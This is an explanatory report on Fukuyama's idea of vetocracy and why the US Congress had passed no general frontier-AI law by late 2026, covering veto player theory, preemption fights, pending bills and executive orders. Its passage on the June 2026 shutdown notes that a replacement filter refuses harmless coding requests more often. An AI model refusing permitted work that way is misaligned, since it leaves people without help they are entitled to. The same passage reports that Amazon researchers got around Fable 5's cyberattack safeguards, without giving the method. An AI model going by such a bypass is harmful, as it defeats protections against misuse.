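# Fukuyama's vetocracy and the failure of the US Congress to legislate on AI

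## What vetocracy means and how veto points block decisions

Vetocracy is a system of government in which so many people and bodies can block decisions that electoral majorities find it very hard to make any. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, coined the word to describe the United States, building on two older terms. A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law, and a "veto point" is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal. The US government has unusually many of both. A federal bill on artificial intelligence (AI) has to get past them, just as a budget or a tax reform does, and if it fails, existing policy stays in force.

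Fukuyama defines vetocracy most carefully in his essay *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, which The American Interest published in December 2013. He describes it as the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". By this definition, a majority must want something and the checks must be what stops it, so the term does not cover a country that is undecided because no majority wants anything in particular.

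### Where the word comes from

The word "vetocracy" appeared in print two years before that essay. In November 2011 a congressional "supercommittee" failed to agree on a plan to cut the deficit, and Fukuyama wrote in the Financial Times that America's checks had "metastasised", in an article titled *Oh for a democratic dictatorship and not a vetocracy* (2011). The word more likely dates from that autumn than from *The Origins of Political Order*, the first volume of his history of political institutions, published earlier that year. *American Political Dysfunction* (2011), which he wrote for The American Interest that October, draws on the book and has the same argument and the same comparison with Britain, but refers only to "veto players". In 2015, the introduction he co-wrote to a series on political reform for The American Interest cited the 2013 essay for the label, not the book.

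The meaning of vetocracy has changed since Fukuyama used it in 2013 for what happens to checks and balances when the parties polarize. *America in Decay*, his 2014 essay for Foreign Affairs, added the courts and interest groups. By 2016, in a newspaper article that CDDRL, his research center at Stanford, excerpted under the title *A few steps to overcome American "vetocracy"*, he described a government paralyzed because well-organized groups could veto what they disliked. These claims differ because a senator who blocks a bill holds a veto under the rules, while a trade association has to get someone with a veto to use it on its behalf.

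### Three causes

In the 2013 essay, Fukuyama gives three causes that he sees as intertwined. One is that American courts and legislators do work that government agencies do in other democracies. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress created new regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but would not give them the rule-making and enforcement powers of their European or Japanese counterparts. Instead, it expanded the right to sue and left much of the enforcement to judges. Private enforcement cases rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s.

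Fukuyama's main example is the dredging of Oakland harbor, which he takes from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland began planning to deepen the harbor for a new class of container ship. The plan needed approval from the EPA, the Army Corps of Engineers and two federal wildlife and fisheries agencies, and then from their counterparts in the state of California. Opponents went to court over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic material, and each new plan took longer and cost more. The EPA responded to the lawsuits by becoming passive. The final plan emerged only in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Fukuyama adds that a comparable expansion in Rotterdam took a fraction of the time. The vetoes in Oakland came after the relevant laws had passed, so a count of failed bills would miss them.

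Interest groups are the next cause. American law forbids explicitly trading money for votes, but it permits what an anthropologist would call gift exchange, in which a politician accepts a donation and later returns an unspecified favor. The essay in The American Interest reports 175 registered lobbying firms in 1971, 2,500 ten years later, and 13,700 lobbyists spending more than $3.5 billion a year by 2009. The last figure counts people rather than firms, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier two. Fukuyama's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. He thinks the simplest response was a hard cap on the size of banks, which Congress could have written in a few pages. Congress instead passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which is hundreds of pages long and instructs regulators to write many more.

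It is uncertain whether lobbyists caused that outcome. Fukuyama concedes that nobody may ever find direct evidence linking donations to particular votes, and he knows that some political scientists find no measurable effect of lobbying on policy. He replies that people would hardly spend so much money for nothing, and that lobbyists often want to bend existing laws rather than obtain new ones. The second reply is good, because researchers who look only at whether bills pass would miss this kind of influence. The first expresses incredulity but offers no proof, so this part of his case has less evidence behind it than the part about the courts.

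The Constitution divides power among a president, two equally strong chambers of Congress, the courts and the states. Fukuyama argues that this arrangement moderated the majority and made it listen while one party dominated. Since the 1980s the two parties have moved apart ideologically and become nearly equal in strength, and the same arrangement now produces the deadlock he calls vetocracy. He points to October 2013, when the Tea Party, a minority wing of the Republican Party, was able to help force a government shutdown and a crisis over the debt ceiling.

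Fukuyama's most frequent example is the difference between how Britain and the United States pass a budget. In Britain, Treasury civil servants draft it on the instructions of the cabinet and the prime minister. The chancellor of the exchequer presents it to the House of Commons, which approves it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American president also proposes a budget, but Fukuyama calls the document "aspirational". Congressional committees work on the budget for months, and party leaders cannot compel their own members to support the result, so they negotiate for votes one deal at a time. Each deal gives lobbyists a chance to influence the budget. Fukuyama admits that the pure British model no longer exists even in Britain, which has added checks of its own, but the contrast still holds because Britain has far fewer veto points than the United States.

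### The path of a federal bill

A bill in Congress usually starts in a committee, whose chair can kill it by never putting it on the agenda, so no member has to explain a vote against it. In the House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority party then decide whether the whole chamber votes on it. Under an informal practice called the Hastert rule, a Speaker may hold back a bill that most of the majority party opposes, even if it would pass with votes from both parties.

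Besides its own committees, the Senate has the filibuster, which means most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that 59 support. According to the 2015 introduction in The American Interest, majorities put up with this because control of the Senate keeps changing hands, and many senators value the power to obstruct when they are in the minority more than the power to legislate when they are in the majority.

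If both chambers pass a bill, they still have to agree on identical text. The president can then veto it, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. If the bill becomes law, the courts can strike it down as unconstitutional or block the rules an agency writes under it. Fukuyama and his co-author describe the system as offering "four bites of the apple". Those who lose a presidential election can fight on in Congress, those who lose there can lobby the agencies, and those who fail with the agencies can sue.

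Some vetoes have little to do with the matter at hand. Any senator can place a "hold" on a presidential nominee, at times anonymously. In 2011 such holds delayed Michael McFaul's appointment as ambassador to Russia. Fukuyama, a friend of McFaul's, relayed a press report that one of the senators responsible wanted a federal facility built in his state. By October 2014 the Senate was holding up about 60 ambassadorships, according to Fukuyama and Myers, *Political Order and Political Decay*, the transcript of a talk on Fukuyama's new book. A hold can leave the office that should carry out a law without a head, though it does not stop the law itself.

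### Veto player theory

How much a veto point matters depends on whether its holder would want to use it. Britain's monarch, for example, must assent to every act of Parliament and never refuses. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory on this question. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. His later book, *Veto Players* (2002), separates institutional veto players, whom a constitution creates, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that all veto players would prefer to the status quo the "winset". When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, a condition he calls policy stability.

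In an invented example, AI policy falls on a line from 0, where developers have no special duties, to 100, where they need a full license to operate. The president's ideal policy is 10. The 60th senator, whose vote a bill needs to get past a filibuster, prefers 30, and the median House member prefers 50. Each accepts only a policy closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The example also assumes that Congress cannot override a veto.

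| Veto player | Ideal policy | Accepts, if the status quo is 0 | Accepts, if the status quo is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 10 | between 0 and 20 | between 5 and 15 |
| 60th senator | 30 | between 0 and 60 | between 15 and 45 |
| Median House member | 50 | between 0 and 100 | between 15 and 85 |

With no duties in force, all three would accept any bill between 0 and 20. A bill at 25 fails because the president is closer to 0 than to 25, even though the senator and the House member would both much prefer it to nothing. Within the range that can pass, the outcome depends on who writes the proposal. Tsebelis calls this actor the agenda setter, and in a presidential system it is the legislature. Congress would send the president a bill just short of 20, and the president would sign it despite preferring 10.

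If the status quo is 15, nothing can pass, because the president will only accept a move down and the other two will only accept a move up. The same holds for every status quo from 10 to 50, since any move helps one end of the group and hurts the other. Congress may therefore be unable to pass a second law for some time after the first. If it moves policy from 0 to 19, the new law falls within that range, and neither its critics nor its supporters can change it until someone's preferences shift or an election replaces someone.

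Adding a fourth veto player whose ideal is 40 to the example doesn't change the results, because that player would accept anything the original three accept. If instead the president's ideal moves from 10 to 25, the original three can agree on anything up to 50 from a status quo of 0, and anything up to 35 from a status quo of 15. They can agree on more because their ideals are closer together, even though no one has gained or lost a veto.

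Tsebelis and Fukuyama largely agree on how veto players block decisions, but they disagree about the effects. Fukuyama thinks the number of American veto players creates a permanent bias towards deficits, because legislators find it easiest to trade spending increases for tax cuts. Tsebelis expects many veto players to preserve whatever a country is used to, such as high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. He doesn't say whether stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. They also disagree about powerful courts, which Fukuyama lists among the causes of gridlock and Tsebelis predicts as a result of it. If the legislature cannot change the law, judges and officials can act more independently because they know it will struggle to reverse them. Both could be right, in which case gridlock and powerful courts reinforce each other.

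### Polarization and disagreement

In *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, a 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether vetocracy is just another name for polarization. Klein, a journalist who did much to popularize Fukuyama's word, had written a book on polarization and sometimes described it as a book on vetocracy. But Klein also found vetocracy in city governments and private companies. Alexander objected that shareholder activism has no obvious link to party politics, and that much local opposition to new housing cuts across party lines.

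Alexander suggests that polarization turns potential veto points into actual ones. The filibuster existed for decades while senators mostly refrained from abusing it, and became a serious obstacle once party pressure pushed them to use every tool they had. This fits the worked example, in which the same three vetoes block more when their holders are further apart. It also fits Fukuyama's usage in *American Political Decay or Renewal* (2016), which lists polarization as one ingredient of vetocracy, alongside checks and balances and well-financed interest groups.

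Polarization can speed up legislation, which is the best evidence that it differs from vetocracy. According to the 2015 introduction in The American Interest, when one party holds both chambers, polarization makes its members vote together and Congress passes more legislation. Under divided government, polarization brings lawmaking to a halt. Congress passed a good deal of major legislation in Barack Obama's first two years as president and very little after Republicans won the House in 2010. A polarized British-style parliament may reverse its policies after each election, but it keeps passing laws.

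Alexander also raised the harder question of why federal regulation keeps growing if the American government cannot do anything. His tentative answer is that a vetocracy can still pass rules that restrain government or companies, and has difficulty only with building and acting. If he is right, a law restraining AI developers should be among the easier ones to pass. Fukuyama, however, does not exempt such rules from vetocracy, as his discussion of bank regulation shows.

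A reviewer of the 2014 book in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes Fukuyama on different grounds. The reviewer objects that he misreads the purposes of the Constitution's framers, and that his ideal of an autonomous agency under a single strong leader ignores the long American tradition of independent commissions. The objection most damaging to the concept of vetocracy is that he mistakes ordinary disagreement for decay. For example, Fukuyama writes as though breaking up the banks were the obvious remedy that lobbyists blocked, but the reviewer asks whether that would mean separating each bank's departments or making several smaller banks that each do everything. Even short laws can be hard to apply. Dodd-Frank's Volcker Rule, which limits risk-taking by banks, takes up only a few sheets of paper, but regulators needed three years and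 nearly 1,000 pages to turn it into workable rules.

The complaint is valid because people may agree that a problem needs fixing while no majority supports any particular fix, which leaves nothing to veto. Vetocracy can still explain why some bills with majority support fail. But anyone who blames it for a bill's failure has to show that a majority wanted the bill, or would have voted for it if given the chance, and identify the veto player who blocked it.

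### Ways out

In 2011 Fukuyama proposed several reforms that needed no constitutional amendment. He wanted the Senate to abolish holds and roll back the filibuster for routine legislation, and he wanted a rule against irrelevant amendments. Above all, he proposed that a small group of legislators, with heavy input from nonpartisan experts, should draft the budget and put it to Congress for a single vote without amendments. Congress had already used that method for trade agreements and closing military bases. Even in 2011, he gave the budget proposal "no chance" in the existing political climate.

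By 2013 Fukuyama was gloomier. He argued that neither party wants to lose its access to interest-group money, and that the public's distrust of government keeps the system in place. Americans will not delegate authority to agencies they distrust, so Congress ties the agencies down with detailed rules. The agencies then perform badly, which confirms the distrust. He still held this view in a September 2026 interview, Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), where he blamed decades of suspicion of the state, on the left as well as the right, for helping to produce the country's current crisis.

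A shock might break the circle. Fukuyama's model is the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace political patronage with hiring on merit. Reformers had campaigned for it, but Congress acted only after a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President James Garfield. A shock does not guarantee reform, however. Fukuyama had expected the 2008 financial crisis to shake the system more than it did, and in the 2014 talk he attributed its weaker effect partly to policymakers' success in limiting the damage.

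Fukuyama distrusts presidential power as a general cure for congressional deadlock, though he grants that parts of the American state already act where Congress cannot. "Vetocracy is only half the story", he writes, since Congress has handed great power to the Federal Reserve, the military and the intelligence agencies, and in 2008 it appropriated $700 billion to rescue the financial system largely on the word of the Bush administration. But in the 2013 essay he warns that giving a president new powers "often creates as many problems as it solves". He has in mind Latin American presidents who obtained emergency powers when their legislatures were deadlocked and often went on to abuse them.

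## How AI bills have stopped in Congress

Congress has passed laws on AI, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of the annual defense bill that Congress enacted over President Donald Trump's veto. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a list of AI bills from December 2025 by the law firm Steptoe, lists it as the only enacted law. That month Congress also passed a defense bill with provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech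 Policy Roundup*.

*A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law. Even narrow bills can sit for months. In Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not moved past introduction. This record alone proves little about vetocracy, since most bills on any subject fail and it doesn't show whether a minority stopped a majority.

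### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Republicans had put it into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority as long as the contents concern the budget. Opponents therefore could not filibuster it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would count as budgetary. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with him, then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to strike the provision. On July 1 the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1.

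Nearly every senator voted to strike the ban, so its defeat cannot be an example of vetocracy. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the ban after the compromise collapsed. But the amendment needed only a simple majority, and the ban's supporters conceded because they had lost theirs.

The House voted 215 to 214 for a huge package of tax cuts and spending changes in which the ban was a minor item, so the vote does not show that a majority there wanted the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known it included the ban and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the package.

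### The defense bill

Supporters of the ban then turned to the annual defense bill. On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans began a last-minute attempt to add preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to the bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). Adding a measure to a must-pass bill is a familiar way around the veto points. *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy*, a winter 2023 essay in American Affairs, recommends this approach to anyone trying to change federal policy and notes that Congress had passed the defense bill 61 years in a row.

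This attempt failed early in December, when Republican leaders dropped the provision from the defense bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they would look for another place to put it. Neither chamber voted on it. The defense bill needs 60 votes to proceed in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats could veto what went into it. Some Republicans also objected, including governors who wanted to keep their states' powers.

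This case is the closest fit to Fukuyama's vetocracy so far, because a minority veto may well have decided the outcome. But there is no clear evidence that a majority supported the proposal. LawAI noted that Republicans had not made its text public, and only five months earlier 99 senators had voted to remove a similar measure. Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill lets it avoid a minority's veto, but it also means the provision doesn't have to win a majority of its own.

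The American Affairs essay describes a similar case from outside AI. Senator Joe Manchin failed to get a broad reform of infrastructure permits into the defense bill, but a narrow exemption for semiconductor factories later got in. In 2025, Congress likewise left out broad preemption of state AI laws and kept narrower provisions on military AI.

### The bargain over preemption

In 2026 the debate shifted from whether to override state laws to what the states' defenders should get in return. The White House offered them little in its March 20 framework. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) summarizes the framework as urging Congress to preempt state laws, avoid creating a new regulator and shield developers from liability. By then Blackburn had produced a draft bill of nearly 300 pages, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI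 Task Force, was preparing his own.

Obernolte found a Democratic partner in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In June they published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered a more balanced trade. According to *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from legislating on how companies build advanced systems, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would face binding federal audits. ArcaMax reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to publish frameworks for their frontier models.

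The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, and listed opponents in industry, civil society and organized labor. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but rejected the preemption. He told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". None of these groups holds a veto in Congress, so they could only persuade members who do.

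On July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. The bill required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

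The next obstacle was the House floor. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Republican leaders held this veto point through their control of the schedule. Members of both parties complained, and *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced their appeal the day before Saxena's report.

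When House leaders keep a popular bill off the floor, a minority is clearly blocking a majority, even though no roll call records it. But the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, in a chamber of 435, when it was introduced. House rules allow 218 members to force a vote by signing a discharge petition. That many signatures would have been good evidence of a blocked majority, and six sponsors and an appeal for action are much weaker evidence. The bill was also less than two months old, and the House had been in recess for much of that time.

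By the end of 2026, Congress had blocked both a ban on state AI regulation and the federal regulation meant to replace it. The Senate's 60-vote threshold protects the status quo, which in AI policy means that states may legislate while the federal government largely does not. The threshold helped Democrats keep preemption out of the defense bill and would help Republicans block a licensing law.

### Three bills and a new majority

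In early December three new or revised proposals were before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive rule |
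|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

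Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Maloy of Utah. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. The original had a Republican lead sponsor and national standards meant to replace a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and no longer has that sponsor, at least for now. Some Republicans therefore appear to want preemption of state laws in exchange for their votes, and few Democrats seem willing to accept it.

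No veto player had yet needed to stop any of the three. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) was released only on November 19, and the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The AI bills will start again in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, promised to move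 bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

In a letter to both candidates, Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that Democrats could hold "as many as 56 seats" in the Senate. Even with that many, they would need four Republicans to get past a filibuster and eleven to override a presidential veto. The American Affairs essay calls one party's control of the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats a "super-trifecta". This happened only once between 1981 and 2023, for seven months in 2009 and 2010.

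No episode in 2025 or 2026 clearly meets Fukuyama's full definition of vetocracy. A future case will meet it if Democrats keep the filibuster and a minority of senators uses it to stop an AI bill that majorities in both chambers support. A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster for legislation, as earlier majorities did for nominations.

### Other explanations

If the bills lacked majorities, something other than veto points must explain why. Disagreement between the parties explains much of it, though less of that disagreement is about the risks of AI than one might expect. The Obernolte-Trahan draft and all three December proposals include some outside check on frontier developers, and the dispute is over what states may do once a federal law exists. According to Tech Policy Press, preemption of state law also divided the parties in December 2025 over two broad bills on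 children's online safety, while many narrower bills won support from both sides. Congress has not passed comprehensive technology legislation in 30 years, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, so the novelty of AI cannot be the whole explanation.

Industry lobbying is another possible explanation. Boston Review (2025) argues that a system with many checkpoints gives well-funded private interests many chances to block reforms they dislike, which fits Fukuyama's account. The events of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this explanation, because AI companies had lobbied for preemption and Congress refused it twice.

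At least one large developer has since asked for federal rules. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges Congress to turn the common elements of laws in California, New York and Illinois into national law. In September 2026 the company wrote to congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company can sincerely want a law and still lobby for a weak one, so its influence may affect a bill's content more than its chances of passing.

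The president's opposition explained Congress's failure to pass AI bills better in March 2026 than in December. The White House framework ruled out a new regulator, which all three December proposals would create. But Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration was by then doing on its own authority. Congress has sent Trump no such bill, so it is unclear whether he would sign a law confirming the power he already has over releases or prefer to keep that power without one.

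In 2023, a lack of expertise was a plausible explanation for Congress's failure to legislate on AI. Merve Hickok told the House Oversight Committee in March of that year that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes under way. Schumer, then Senate majority leader, tried to build bipartisan support but held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a consequential mistake. By 2026 members had produced hundreds of pages of detailed text, so a lack of expertise no longer explains much. MacCleery also rejects the conventional explanation that AI is hard to regulate, the technology moves too fast and lawmakers lack technical expertise.

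### Europe and Britain

The number of vetoes does not seem to explain by itself why AI bills have stopped in Congress. The European Union also has several, and it adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments, meaning 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. LawAI calls the AI Act the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI.

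The EU's AI Act nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the large models that underlie many AI products. Together they have almost half of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth state to block the act. They won softer rules and then voted for it. European governments also had reason to compromise, because they feared that 27 national laws would split the single market. Many members of Congress defend state laws and see no such danger in having 50 of them. This fits Tsebelis's point that the distance between veto players' positions matters more than the number of players.

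Britain has hardly any veto points, but by the end of 2025 it had not regulated frontier AI either. The Labour Party had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and in July 2024 it won 411 of 650 seats in the House of Commons, a majority that lets a British government pass almost any law it wants. No veto player stopped the bill, but ministers repeatedly put it off and had not introduced it by the end of 2025. Britain's inaction weakens any argument that infers from Congress's inaction alone that American institutions caused it.

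### Who calls it vetocracy

Few writers apply Fukuyama's term "vetocracy" to AI, and the clearest example uses it to argue against regulation. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer warns against requiring developers to prove a technology safe before they release it. He thinks such rules accumulate into a "vetocracy" of mandates and restrictions that keeps companies from learning by trial and error. He is describing regulators who block innovation, so a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would create a vetocracy in his sense. In Fukuyama's sense, a minority that blocked such a law against the wishes of a majority would be an example of vetocracy.

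In *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, published by the think tank AEI, Rinehart (2024) applies the term "vetocracy" to housing, power plants and new businesses. He argues that Fukuyama uses it too narrowly, because agencies and local governments have vetoes too. But he separates vetocracy from red tape. He thinks a law that regulates conduct should be judged on its merits, while vetocracy is the needless delay that comes from giving too many people a chance to stop something. By that distinction, Thierer's objection to precautionary rules is mostly an objection to red tape. The American Affairs essay, which doesn't discuss AI, stays closest to Fukuyama and names five American veto structures: two legislative chambers, the filibuster, a separate president, litigation and federalism.

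Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) makes the same argument without using the word "vetocracy". It imagines a future in which countries with parliamentary governments reform their civil services to cope with AI, while the filibuster, judicial review and disputes between agencies stall American reforms. In its scenario, panicked lawmakers, each with a special interest to protect, produce proposals "that go nowhere". Even in this pessimistic forecast, Congress and the White House take steps to regulate frontier AI companies by about 2031.

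## What presidents and states have done without a federal law

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but two presidents have issued orders on AI, several states have written their own rules, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced one company to withdraw its two newest models.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote. It can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, but it cannot give them new powers over private companies, because those have to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it ruled that no law allowed Harry Truman's order for the government to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War. An order also lasts only until a president revokes it.

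President Joe Biden based the strictest part of his October 30, 2023 executive order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report the training to the Commerce Department and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. No company needed permission to release a model. Commerce proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

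Biden's order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump used his general authority as president to sign another order telling agencies to find and undo policies made under Biden's order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that in doing so he discarded tools for finding the kind of risk his administration was reacting to by June 2026.

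On December 11, 2025, days after Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can cancel a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. He told Commerce to list the state laws it found onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also told two other agencies to look for ways to displace state laws with federal rules. The law firm Lathrop GPM's alert *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats his next major order, in June 2026, as building on this one.

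That next order nearly failed. A draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and the White House had invited executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, each spoke to the president the night before. By early afternoon on May 21, he had postponed the ceremony. Sacks dropped his opposition once the 90 days became 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The president is the only formal veto player for an executive order, but people with access to him can still persuade him to block it.

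Trump signed the shorter version on June 2. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites only his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

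Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets the clause as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the clause applies only to powers derived from section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used some of that authority.

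### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

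Accounts differ on what happened next. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

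The letter allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everybody. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that it had spent weeks negotiating, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

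On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, whereas the government had not publicly explained its concern when the first lawsuit was filed. The available evidence favors Anthropic's view of how serious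 the bypass was, but doesn't settle whether officials acted unreasonably on June 12, when they had a warning from a credible company and little time to check it.

OpenAI was also affected. In late June, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without a letter from Commerce. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that a developer now needs permission to release a frontier model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, reached the same view in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, and thought the June 2 order had created a licensing regime in practice despite section 3(c).

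### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company shares controlled technology with a Canadian engineer working in California, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to Canada. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

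Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the regulation. But the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

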